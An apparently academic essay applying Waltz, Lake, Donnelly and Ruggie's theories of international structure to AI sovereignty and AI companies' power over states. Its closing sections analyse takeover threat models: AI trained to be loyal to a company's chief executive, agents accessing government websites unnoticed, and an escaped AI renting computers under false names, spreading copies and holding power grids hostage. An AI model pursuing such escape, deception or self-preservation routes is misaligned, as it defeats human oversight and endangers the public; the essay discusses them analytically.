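The political scientist David Lake thinks the trouble with cases like these comes from a legalistic idea of authority. In this view, the right to command belongs to an office created by a higher law, and since no such law stands above states, no state can have authority over another. In an interview excerpted in the journal Millennium (2012), Lake asked who enforces a country's constitution. Nobody stands above the parties to it, so it binds them only as far as they accept its rules, and he called it "nothing more than an anarchic agreement". If acceptance is enough to create authority within a country, it could also create authority between countries.

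Lake therefore treats authority as a relationship. His 2003 essay *The New Sovereignty in International Relations* ties it to commands that people expect others to obey without coercion. One state has authority over another when the weaker accepts that the stronger may decide certain matters for it, usually in return for protection. The more matters the stronger state regulates, the more hierarchical the relationship and the less sovereignty the weaker state retains. On this view, sovereignty is a matter of degree, and recognised states have very different amounts of it.

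Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, accepts Waltz's claim that the system as a whole is anarchic. He objects to the inference that every relationship within it must be anarchic too, which he calls a fallacy of division. Similarly, a crowd in a railway station has no one in charge, but it may include a sergeant who commands a platoon. The political scientist James Morrow put the thesis more strongly when he praised Lake's book *Hierarchy in International Relations* for showing that hierarchical relations, not anarchy, characterise international politics.

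An earlier article by Lake compared how the two superpowers organised their allies after 1945. He located hierarchy in the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves open. Each member of an alliance keeps that right, while in an empire the centre holds it. Wikisum's study notes on the article, *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations*, summarise the Soviet side. Moscow's partners mostly feared it more than they feared the West, so it could not rely on them as free allies. Controlling them took little effort because the Red Army had occupied their territory while fighting Germany, and until 1956 the Soviet Union also extracted considerable resources from them. The Soviet Union chose an informal empire, and the United States chose a looser alliance.

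The comparison is persuasive as history, but it is hard to reconcile with Lake's later definition. If authority cannot rest on coercion, the Soviet Union controlled Hungary in 1956 but had no authority over it, and one of the clearest cases of hierarchy between states becomes doubtful.

Lake also has statistical evidence that bears directly on self-help. A state that must provide for its own security should be reluctant to leave its defence to another, yet he found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence, relative to the size of their economies, than states outside them. He concluded that they give up some sovereignty in exchange for protection. He told the interviewer that in his book he also found that subordinate states trade more with one another and join the dominant state's military coalitions more often. Dominant states are more likely to help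 their subordinates in a crisis.

How much this proves depends on what Lake measured. Nobody can observe authority directly, so Lake relied on signs such as American military bases, links between exchange rates, and dependence on American trade. A base may show that the host accepts American authority, but it also means that American soldiers are there to defend the host. Waltz's simpler explanation predicts the same low defence spending by protected states as Lake's does. When a superpower provides most of an alliance's strength, a small member's contribution hardly affects the outcome, so that member saves its money.

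Waltz and Lake would disagree about cases in which a protected state refuses to go along. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from NATO's integrated command and told American forces to leave the country, which they had done by the following spring. Waltz could argue that if a subordinate state can cancel the authority over it at will, the arrangement is only a contract. Lake could answer that consent is still consent when it can be withdrawn, and that most countries with American bases have never asked the Americans to leave.

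### Donnelly's three test cases

Jack Donnelly of the University of Denver goes further than Lake and rejects the whole three-part definition. In *Rethinking political structures* (2009), he argues that no version of it could describe political structures adequately. His later work tests it on three simple societies without a government: Hobbes's state of nature, bands of foragers, and a system of great powers.

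In Thomas Hobbes's imagined state of nature, people live with no common power over them. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help, and they all do much the same things to stay alive. Waltz's definition would class this as an anarchy of like units with evenly spread capabilities. Hobbes expected these conditions to lead to a war of every man against every man.

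Donnelly's foragers live in small mobile groups and eat their food within a day or so of finding it. Anthropologists call such societies immediate-return, and the Hadza of Tanzania are a well-known example. Nobody in the band can give orders. Its members do similar work, apart from differences of age and sex, and none is much more powerful than the rest. Each of Waltz's three parts therefore has the same value as in Hobbes's case, but in Donnelly's account the results are very different. Foragers share their food and do not worry about relative gains. In a 2012 article he added that they do not wage war or balance against the strong.

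Foragers are a good counter-example because they live in anarchy and wish to survive, which under Waltz's theory should be enough to produce balance-of-power politics. Anthropologists disagree about how peaceful such bands were, but Donnelly's argument requires only that some of them lived without preparing to defend themselves against one another. A defender of Waltz might reply that foragers have little worth stealing, know one another well, and can leave when they quarrel. These explanations are sensible, but they all rely on something outside Waltz's three parts, such as technology, geography or custom. If they are right, anarchy produces self-help only when other conditions make people dangerous to one another.

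The third case is great-power systems, which Waltz built his theory to explain. Donnelly (2023), in *The Tripartite Conception of Structure*, calls Waltz's picture of them "wildly inaccurate" on all three dimensions. States rank above other actors, and great powers above other states. Great powers, lesser states and non-state actors also have different political functions. On capabilities, Donnelly compares counting the great powers to describing a society's distribution of wealth by its number of billionaires.

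Much of the disagreement over rank comes from the word "hierarchy". Waltz used it for a right to command, whereas Donnelly uses it for any established ranking of superiors and inferiors. *Rethinking political structures* uses Donnelly's sense to distinguish three kinds of order. In an autarchic order nobody outranks anybody, as in the state of nature. A single-hierarchic order has one ranking, as in an army. A heterarchic order has several rankings, which need not agree. Today's international organisations illustrate the last kind. Britain and France can veto decisions of the United Nations Security Council, but Germany, which has a larger economy than either, cannot. At the International Monetary Fund votes depend mainly on economic weight, so Germany outranks them both. In the General Assembly every member state has one vote, however small it is.

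The Security Council is good evidence for Donnelly's claim that rank is more than strength, because the permanent members have kept their privileges while their relative power has changed a great deal. The Council also has a right to command, since the United Nations Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions. But it has no army of its own and cannot bind a permanent member that uses its veto. A small state may therefore be in something like a hierarchy with the Council, but the five permanent members are not. Waltz defined the structure of the system by its major units, so by his definition the system would still be anarchic.

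Donnelly's full framework has five parts: ranking; the division of a system into separate segments; the privileged status of certain kinds of actor; norms and institutions; and technology and geography. Including technology in the structure greatly affects any argument about AI, because a technology that Waltz would classify as a unit-level change could, for Donnelly, alter the structure without changing who commands whom or how many great powers there are.

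### How far Waltz's reply works

Waltz's reply, that extra categories add description but weaken explanation, is strongest against schemes that mainly classify. *Beyond Anarchy*, for example, sorts political organisations by three features: how much the centre's bargains differ between members, how much autonomy the central authorities have, and whether the centre or the members hold the power to confer authority. The eight resulting ideal types are the national state, the empire, and symmetric and asymmetric versions of federations, confederations and "conciliar systems". The paper suggests that elements of these types are probably present at every scale of world politics. That may well be true, but if nearly every arrangement contains several of the types, identifying them is not yet enough to predict what will happen.

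Waltz's critics have not agreed on what should replace anarchy as the field's basic concept. Duck of Minerva's *After Anarchy?* (2025) lists three candidates. One is hierarchy, which some scholars use to mean legitimate authority and others to mean inequalities such as those of race, class and gender. Another is heterarchy, Philip Cerny's term for competing partial hierarchies that cut across borders and economic sectors. The third is Justin Rosenberg's multiplicity, the existence of many societies side by side. Each concept describes something real, but Cerny's prediction of "durable disorder" is broad enough to fit most outcomes.

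The reply is much weaker against Lake, because his sliding scale yields a prediction about defence budgets, not just a richer description. That prediction holds, even if a rival explanation fits the same figures. The reply does not address Donnelly's argument about foragers at all, because that argument needs no extra categories. The foragers satisfy Waltz's own conditions yet behave in ways his theory rules out.

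Still, Waltz and Lake are partly answering different questions. Waltz asked whether anyone rules the whole system, and a yes or no is enough for that. Lake asks how a particular weaker state lives with a stronger one, and his scale suits that question better. The criticisms most weaken Waltz's inference from anarchy to self-help. The absence of a ruler makes self-help possible, but the example of the foragers suggests that people also need reasons to fear one another. States with large armies on their borders have usually had such reasons.

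### Renting defence from a foreign AI supplier

Suppose a dozen small states rent their air defences from one foreign supplier. An AI system identifies incoming missiles and drones, decides which to intercept and directs the launchers. The models run in data centres in the supplier's country, under that country's laws, and the supplier can suspend the service. Foreign air forces that fly the American F-35 fighter already have a milder form of this dependence, because they rely on the United States for spare parts and software updates.

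Waltz would first ask his questions about authority. The clients still decide whether to fight, and they owe the supplier only its fee. But the launchers on their soil are of little use without the foreign software, so they have accepted specialisation in defence, where Waltz thought it dangerous. He would class the arrangement as anarchy with unusually high dependence, and would expect the clients to be uneasy about it. They might keep older radars working, pay for a second system, or demand copies of the models that they could run at home.

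Donnelly would describe the same world as heterarchic. The clients remain the supplier country's equals in law, and some may outrank it in finance or trade, but they rank below it in air defence. The world was already heterarchic, so its basic type of order has not changed, but it has gained another ranking. Because Donnelly's framework includes technology, he could call that a change of structure where Waltz would see none.

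In Lake's view, the relationship would be partly hierarchical, whatever the contracts called it, if they let the supplier's government decide when the system may fire and the clients came to treat those decisions as binding. Suppose that government switched off one client's defences during a border dispute it disapproved of. Waltz would expect the other clients to hurry to build a second system, because in his theory states must look after themselves. Lake would have the better explanation if they instead asked for clearer rules about what they could do in future disputes, and kept to them.

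## Functional differentiation: why Waltz drops it and Ruggie keeps it

The small states that rent their air defences are handing a vital task to other states, which Waltz expected states to avoid. He thought anarchy discourages this so strongly that he could leave functional differentiation, the second part of his definition, out of international structure. Ruggie thinks leaving it out was Waltz's most serious mistake.

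### Why anarchy keeps states alike

Self-help and competition give every government reason to keep its own army and tax office, even if a neighbour could do the work better for less. A division of tasks among states could last only if an authority stopped each state from exploiting the others' reliance on it, and only a hierarchy provides such an authority. Waltz concluded that states will remain "like units" as long as anarchy lasts.

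The argument shows only that states have reason to try to be alike, and some small states hardly try. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighter jets, and their NATO allies have taken turns patrolling their airspace since 2004. Waltz could answer that he defined structure by the major powers, none of which has given up its air force. Donnelly (2023), in *Functional Differentiation and Distribution of Capabilities*, objects that the major powers are a special case, because they perform managerial functions that lesser powers do not. Waltz also stressed these functions, but he attributed them to the major powers' greater strength, which belongs to the third part of his definition.

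### Integration and interdependence

Waltz's contrast between the integrated parts of a country and merely interdependent states closely follows Durkheim's contrast between two kinds of society. In a mechanical society, such as a league of clans, every part does roughly the same work, and one can leave without much harm to the rest. Similarly, when Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, both countries carried on much as before because each already had its own parliament, courts and army. In an organic society, the parts do different jobs and cannot manage alone, just as a hospital that lost all its anaesthetists would have to stop performing surgery.

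The amount of trade between two countries is therefore a poor guide to how much they depend on each other. In the 1960s the economist Richard Cooper showed that flows of goods and money responded much more to small price differences between countries than they had before 1914, and many people took this as a sign of growing interdependence. Waltz drew the opposite conclusion, because buyers who will change suppliers to save a few per cent can do without any particular supplier. The political importance of a trade tie depends on how much the countries would lose by breaking it.

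Waltz also thought that interdependence falls when there are fewer great powers, because each tends to be larger and large countries do more of their business at home. Ruggie objects that Waltz counts only the great powers' dependence.

### Ruggie's medieval case

By Waltz's own account, medieval Europe was an anarchy, because neither the pope nor the Holy Roman Emperor could command everyone else. Yet it worked very differently from the Europe of sovereign states that followed, and a shift of power among countries cannot explain the difference. Ruggie calls the transition from the medieval to the modern system the most important change of context in international politics in a thousand years. Waltz's theory cannot describe it, because both systems were anarchies.

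Feudal rule rested on personal ties between lords and vassals. A vassal held a fief, usually land, on condition of service, and the right to govern the people living there came with it. Several people could hold valid titles to the same land. Ruggie borrows an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, who imagined a king of France writing letters on the same day to three rulers, none of them clearly a subject or clearly a foreigner. The count of Flanders was the king's vassal, but an unruly one. The count of Luxembourg was a prince of the Empire who also drew a yearly pension from the French king as a kind of fief. The king of Sicily ruled his own kingdom but belonged to the French royal house.

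Two rulers could each be the other's lord, for different pieces of land. Cities, merchant leagues and universities counted as legitimate political actors for some purposes, and any of them might receive the right to send envoys. The line between home and foreign affairs was slow to form. In 1547, for example, the French crown fixed the number of its secretaries of state at four, and each looked after one quarter of France and the foreign lands next to it.

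Ruggie argues that Waltz misunderstood the sociologists' term "differentiation". Waltz took it to mean the differences between units, but Ruggie says it means the basis on which they are separate from one another. Medieval rulers had overlapping rights, an arrangement Ruggie calls heteronomous, whereas a modern state has sole authority within its borders. Ruggie compares this exclusive sovereignty to modern private property, which is above all a right to keep other people out, and which took hold in Europe over the same period. Since the medieval and modern arrangements are both anarchies, the second part of Waltz's definition can vary under anarchy.

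A state that is sovereign in this sense can be under heavy foreign pressure and still be the only lawful authority on its territory. Ruggie was answering the many writers of his time who thought sovereignty was losing its relevance because states could no longer manage their economies alone. He compared it to private property, which governments constantly tax and regulate, even though ownership still affects when and how they may interfere. Embassies show how seriously early modern states took exclusion. Having closed their territories to one another's authority, they could communicate only by tolerating small areas of foreign jurisdiction.

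### Dynamic density

One possible cause of so large a change comes from Durkheim, who thought that societies change as the number of units in them grows (their "volume") and as dealings among those units become more numerous, faster and more varied (their "dynamic density"). Waltz has a version of volume, since he counts the great powers, but he treats dynamic density as part of process. In his model, structure affects process, but process never affects structure.

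Ruggie draws on the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas to show how density might change structure. In their account of Europe between 1300 and 1700, population growth put pressure on land and migration widened markets. Protection had to cover larger areas as commerce and warfare changed. Rulers seeking revenue reorganised property rights and government in response. The economy grew where their interests happened to favour efficient arrangements, as in the Netherlands and Britain. In Ruggie's reading, many such small pressures helped to replace one basis of separation with another.

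Ruggie was careful about extending the argument to the future. The rulers of that period imposed much of the change from above as they gained control of the new states, and nobody can do that for the world as a whole. In an earlier paper, he had tentatively concluded that growing global transactions were making states adapt their exclusive rights without abandoning them. He complained that Waltz's theory explains how the system reproduces itself but not how it could become a different one.

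### Waltz's answer in 1986

The political scientist Robert Keohane sided with Ruggie in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*. He thought Waltz's theory was seriously incomplete and wanted more attention to international institutions and to changes in what governments can do. His essay introduced a volume in which Waltz replied to both.

Waltz thought that Ruggie had misread Durkheim. In Durkheim's account, a society's structure changes when its parts stop being alike and take on different jobs. The old segments have to break down first, typically as a growing population fights over scarce resources, and the winners then take the larger tasks and leave the smaller ones to the losers. Waltz saw nothing like this in the change from medieval to modern Europe. Property rights changed within societies, but the units went on looking after themselves. He thought the system would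 be transformed only if the rule among states, to take care of yourself, were replaced by the rule under a government, to specialise. Trade would not be enough, and he quoted Durkheim's remark that business across frontiers does not abolish them.

Waltz conceded that dynamic density could break an old system apart, and that events among the units can change a system or even replace it, though he found replacement hard to imagine. But he would not include these causes in his definition of structure. He argued that if property rights belong to structure because they affect how states deal with one another, then so do ideologies, nuclear weapons and an endless list of other things. He also wanted a definition that would fit any place where independent powers compete. He thought politics had looked much the same in China's Warring States period and in the India of Kautilya, the ancient writer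 on statecraft.

Waltz was right to keep ideologies and weapons out of his definition of structure, but exclusive jurisdiction meets his own criterion for inclusion, which is that structure should describe how units stand in relation to one another. A state can hold an ideology regardless of its relations with others, but it has exclusive jurisdiction only if nobody else has a rightful claim inside its borders.

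Ruggie's case is weaker on consequences. He needs to show that overlapping rights produced different politics, yet he notes that rulers resisted the papacy when it threatened to stand above them, much as later states resisted would-be conquerors. That sounds like the balancing Waltz would expect in any anarchy. The basis of separation probably belongs in a description of international structure, but Ruggie has not shown how much it explains about war and peace.

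### Sovereign AI programmes

AI is a current test of Waltz's and Ruggie's ideas, because most governments depend on foreigners for it. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the linked processors that train and run AI models, while China had 15 per cent. In 2024 the United States had 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three.

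Many governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that help a country make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure, without necessarily producing everything itself. This is close to Waltz's idea that a sovereign state decides for itself how to cope with its problems.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of these programmes. In August, CNAS (2026) found that only a few places, such as India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, had working programmes for all three of computing power, models and data. Many more had isolated projects, some not yet running. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* adds that most countries with model projects adapt open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Many also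 train weaker models from scratch, and CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026.

So far this looks like copying, since countries as different as India and Britain are paying for the same kinds of things. Brookings warns that some of the public money may be spent on duplicated or stranded investments. Waltz would have expected the duplication, but that does not prove that self-help caused it. Brookings also lists economic competitiveness and cultural and linguistic inclusion among governments' motives. A government that pays for a model in its national language may fear only that no foreign company will make a good one.

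Chatham House, a London institute of international affairs, describes the motive closest to Waltz's. It finds that middle powers are increasingly worried about the legal risks of relying on foreign providers, especially American ones, and are turning to domestic computing and open-source models as a result. They remain dependent, however, because a country that builds a national data centre to avoid American cloud companies usually ends up relying on another layer of American technology, as CNAS points out. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any near-term project outside China that would be wholly independent of the United States.

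There is also evidence that states are specialising. Chatham House describes Singapore as concentrating on AI talent and on applications in finance and urban planning. Segal finds that middle powers are seeking an advantage in one part of the industry, such as chips, energy or data centres. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, observes that states may seek sovereignty over some components while depending on foreign suppliers for others. It adds that, for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it.

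Several institutes want governments to go further in this direction. The World Economic Forum's *Rethinking AI Sovereignty* advises investing where a country has a comparative advantage and relying on partners for the rest. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that full self-sufficiency is too expensive and too slow, and for most countries impossible. Both are in effect urging states to specialize, which Waltz thought safe only under a government. The Tony Blair Institute calls the wish to do everything at home instinctive, and Waltz would have attributed that wish to anarchy.

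Specialising in an industry is also different from dividing up the work of government, which is what Waltz meant by functional differentiation. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it also taxes, runs courts and maintains armed forces, as Singapore does. States still duplicate one another on the tasks Waltz cared about, and many are adding AI policy to those tasks. Industrial specialisation increases their dependence without making them unlike units.

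The dependence is more dangerous the harder it is to end. A ministry that can replace one foreign chatbot with another in a week depends little on either supplier. If it has its own copy of an open-weight model, the supplier cannot take that copy back, though the ministry may miss later improvements. Chips are harder to replace. Those already installed will keep working after an embargo, but a country that cannot make or buy new ones will fall behind. Waltz would still say that such cases mostly concern lesser powers, but most states are lesser powers, so Ruggie's complaint about counting only the great powers has some force here.

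### What would count as a change

For structure to change on Waltz's terms, major powers would have to formally divide tasks among themselves. Suppose several agreed that one would train all their frontier models, another would run their cyber defences and a third would watch for missiles. Each then disbanded its own agencies for the other tasks. If a central authority enforced the agreement, the states would become parts of a hierarchy, and the division of tasks would follow from that. A joint laboratory or shared data centre would fall far short, because members could withdraw and still do everything a state does.

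Such a bargain would be harder for Waltz to explain if it lasted with nobody to enforce it. His theory implies that the partners would keep some reserve capacity, or rebuild it at the first serious quarrel. If they still relied on one another for defence after such a quarrel, anarchy would not keep states alike in the way he thought, and he would have no reason to drop functional differentiation from the definition.

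Ruggie would look for a change in the rights that governments claim over the same AI service. Laws already reach across borders. Since 2018 American authorities have been able to demand data from American providers even if it is stored abroad, and the European Union's AI Act covers foreign developers who sell into its market. But governments that respond by moving their data and models onto domestic servers are defending exclusive jurisdiction, which suggests that they still regard it as the norm.

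Other new arrangements also fit within sovereignty. Estonia keeps backup copies of government data in Luxembourg, in a "data embassy" that Luxembourg has agreed to treat much like an ordinary embassy. CNAS counted six new sub-national AI projects in the first half of 2026, in regions including Bavaria, Tamil Nadu and Sarawak. These projects add a level of government to AI policy, but each region holds its powers under a national constitution.

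Suppose a hospital in Nairobi relies on a diagnostic model that runs in Ireland and belongs to an American company. Kenya, the European Union and the United States might all regulate it. Sovereignty would be intact as long as each could permit or refuse the others' authority within its own territory. On Ruggie's reading, the structure would have changed if such arrangements became general and permanent, so that several authorities held rights over the same service and none could revoke the others' rights. The hospital would then answer to each authority for different purposes, as a medieval landholder answered to several lords. Waltz would still call the world an anarchy of like units, because no state would have gained a general right to command another.

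AI might also provide the kind of pressure Ruggie described in writing about dynamic density. Programs that negotiate, buy and give advice across borders could make transactions too numerous and fast for officials to check one by one, and governments might decide that exclusive control was no longer worth maintaining. But the internet has multiplied cross-border transactions since 1983, and states have mostly responded by extending their own rules. AI could help them extend those rules further, because it can also inspect transactions cheaply.

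## Whether AI companies or AI systems could become units of the system

Waltz's definition of international structure counts only states as units, so it leaves out the companies that own AI models. In the 1970s, many scholars argued that theories centred on states were out of date because multinational corporations, banks and guerrilla movements did so much across borders. Waltz replied in his 1979 book that states have never been the only international actors, but that only the major actors define a structure, just as only the important sellers define a market.

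Waltz also argued that the field would need a theory denying states their central role only if non-state actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few minor states. That condition is demanding. Walmart, for example, takes in more money each year than most governments but is not a great power.

The condition reflects Waltz's view that states set the terms on which everyone else operates. They may leave companies alone for decades, but they rewrite the rules when something important is at stake. This view is hard to test because it fits both regulation, which sets the terms, and inaction, which on Waltz's account is permission to carry on. The useful cases are those in which a government and a company want incompatible things, and AI produced several in 2026.

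### Waltz's bet on states

Waltz asked whether the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda were more likely to exist in a hundred years than Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the Canadian tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He bet on the states, "perhaps even on Uganda".

Forty-seven years later, five of the six states and four of the five companies still exist, so the two groups have survived at nearly the same rate. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Massey-Ferguson came close to bankruptcy around 1980, renamed itself Varity in 1986 and later sold its tractor business to an American firm, which still uses the old name. Uganda, which seemed the least likely of the six states to last, survived a Tanzanian invasion that overthrew Idi Amin in the year the book came out.

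The Soviet Union's collapse is awkward for Waltz because the state he lost was a superpower. But fifteen other states took over its territory, and no company did. His list also makes companies seem more durable than they are, because he picked some of the largest in the world and most firms die much younger. In any case, the bet is about how long actors last rather than how they rank, and Ford could survive until 2079 without ever rivalling a great power.

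### The case for AI companies

The argument that AI companies now meet Waltz's condition starts with who funds the research. Governments paid for much of the research behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas private firms are paying for AI. Segal reports that the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. He quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

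Companies also control who may use their products. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content moderation. The political analyst Ian Bremmer, whom he cites, goes further and says technology companies have a form of sovereignty over digital space. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite internet service, has already used similar control in wartime. In September 2022 he turned down an urgent Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet.

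Heads of government have begun to treat the companies' leaders with some ceremony. InternetUA's *Новий світовий порядок* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an Axios report, says that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the French company Mistral sat with the leaders of the largest democracies at the June G7 summit in France. Sam Altman of OpenAI also met separately with many of those leaders. Newman's *The table Carney wants a seat at?* (2026) argues that private firms, rather than states, are now writing the rules of the AI era.

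*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) makes a theoretical case that AI may spread power beyond states to corporations, campaign groups and even wealthy individuals, partly because so much of the innovation takes place outside governments' control. If that went far enough, it would bring what the paper calls a "systems transition", which can include a change in the nature of the political units. He, Wivel and colleagues do not think one has occurred. Most states still uphold sovereignty, and the United States and China still act as though great powers are what matter.

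The spending figures are weak evidence that AI companies meet Waltz's condition. They combine the budgets of many competing companies, so no single company controls the total. "Nearly every country" also allows for exceptions, and those could be the great powers, which are the states Waltz asked about. Starlink is a weak example too, because Ukraine is not a great power and Musk later said that he would have switched the service on if the American president had ordered it. At the G7 summit, Altman told the leaders that OpenAI is an American company and will follow American law. He also urged them not to hand their responsibilities to laboratories like his.

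### Governments against companies in 2026

The clearest test of an AI company's power against a state's came on 12 June, when the US government issued an export-control order covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), Anthropic disabled both. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of the month, after its own review of the security concerns. The government decided when the models were disabled and when they were restored. Anthropic could make its case to officials, but it complied with the order.

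The order also bears on Segal's warning about weaker states. Foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington. In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), Ross Douthat drew the lesson that if models made and regulated in America spread through the world's economies, the US government will control the on-off switch. A company's power to cut off a small country therefore belongs partly to its home government, which can use that power or forbid the company to use it.

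OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) discusses this alongside a June executive order on early government access to top models, which called the arrangement voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but the government had a much stronger instrument available, as Anthropic had found, and a company in that position has to consider the consequences of refusing.

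Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its Claude models. It wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government would not accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Segal calls this an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other firms, and notes that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time.

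Courts have disagreed about the designations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

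Anthropic did refuse a great power, and it kept its conditions and stayed in business. But it was refusing a customer's terms, and it suffered for doing so. It then asked American judges to protect it under the American constitution, as a subject of a state would. If Anthropic had been a unit of the international system, it would have had to pursue its dispute with the Pentagon through diplomacy or force.

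The dispute over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, is less clear. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, partly because China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows models before release and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime.

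In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. The companies announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The government thus seems to have had a large say over publication, but the companies may have turned down its bigger request.

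The companies also knew about the weaknesses before officials did, and officials learned of them from the companies. No order can quickly remove that advantage. Segal argues more generally that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than their regulators do, so a breakthrough may catch a government unprepared. A state that has to ask a company what it has found still has authority over the company, but depends on it to answer truthfully.

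The strongest evidence against Waltz may be the "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed at the White House on 29 September. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that when officials and companies tried to calm fears about encryption in December, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, reminded the companies of their promises in the accord.

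Waltz would say that the companies police themselves under the accord by the government's permission. The June order suggests that he would be right for now, because the same administration had already shown that it could make one of them withdraw its best models. But permission can become hard to take back if a government comes to rely on the companies for its defence and for its knowledge of what their systems can do. So far the companies have had the most freedom to act where American law protected them or officials needed their help, and the least where the government gave a direct order. None has claimed a right to disobey the state it operates in.

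All these disputes took place in the United States. Segal finds that Chinese companies' interests do not always match their government's, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command and steers the companies' work towards its own goals. A Chinese company therefore looks even less likely to become a separate unit of the system.

### A company that its own state could not command

The English East India Company came much closer to being a unit than any AI developer has. By 1803 it had about 200,000 soldiers, more than the British army. It ruled and taxed large parts of India, minted coins, made treaties and fought wars, so Indian rulers had good reason to treat it as a rival power. But although it acted as a unit in India, it remained subject to Parliament. It held its monopoly by charter from the British state, which tightened its supervision of the Company in 1773 and 1784 and took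 over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks an AI company could escape that fate. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that the leading developers are now only a few months apart, which makes their products fairly interchangeable. If AI begins to speed up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months will represent much more progress. The leading company could then have systems far more powerful than any competitor's, and perhaps more powerful than anything a government could use to defend itself.

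Cotra sees two ways the company might then gain power over the state. The armed forces and police might come to depend entirely on its AI. If the company had trained that AI to be loyal to its chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by double agents. Or the company might keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten the US military.

Waltz would treat these as very different events. The first is a kind of coup. The United States would keep its territory, army and place among the great powers, and foreign governments would face the same unit under new rulers. Waltz would have to class this as a unit-level change, however terrible it was for Americans. The second could create a new unit, as a successful secession does. A company that could hold off the US military on its own would no longer be under anybody's command, and it would also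 meet Waltz's condition about rivalling the great powers.

The argument depends heavily on AI progressing fast. If progress is gradual, competitors catch up and the government has time to act. Even if progress is fast, a company preparing to defy the state would need chips, electricity and staff, all within the state's reach, and would have to hide its preparations until it was too late to stop them. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay as Linch thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies. Waltz would also have expected this, since it is what he meant by states rewriting the rules.

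Cotra would like the law to require companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. A third party would have to check that they complied. A government could try to keep several companies evenly matched, but Cotra thinks a tighter race would leave less time to make the systems safe. All these measures require a state that can still give companies orders, so it would have to adopt them early.

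### What an AI system would need to count as a unit

An AI system might also become a unit without belonging to any company. Waltz never considered this, but his account of units implies that the AI would need its own aims, resources, some means of defence, and freedom from any state's command.

To count as a unit, an AI system would need aims that it kept to when its makers wanted something else. It would not have to be conscious or hate anybody, since Waltz assumed only that units want to survive. Cotra thinks that training could easily give AI systems incentives to undermine human control. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and Görgen writes that the company did not notice. But an agent may break into a website simply because that is the quickest way to finish a task somebody gave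 it. That would be a failure of control, but it would not show that the agent had a policy of its own.

Resources are harder for an AI system to obtain. It runs on chips located in some state's territory, and it needs electricity and people to replace broken parts. A system that had escaped its makers might rent computers under false names with money it had earned or stolen. It could perhaps last for years, as smuggling networks do. But those networks survive by avoiding states, and no one considers them great powers.

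A unit must also be able to protect itself when others find it. An AI system might keep copies in many countries, so that no single government could remove them all. If the copies that survived an attack could shut down the attacker's power grid, the AI system would have something like a second-strike force, and much stronger states might leave it alone.

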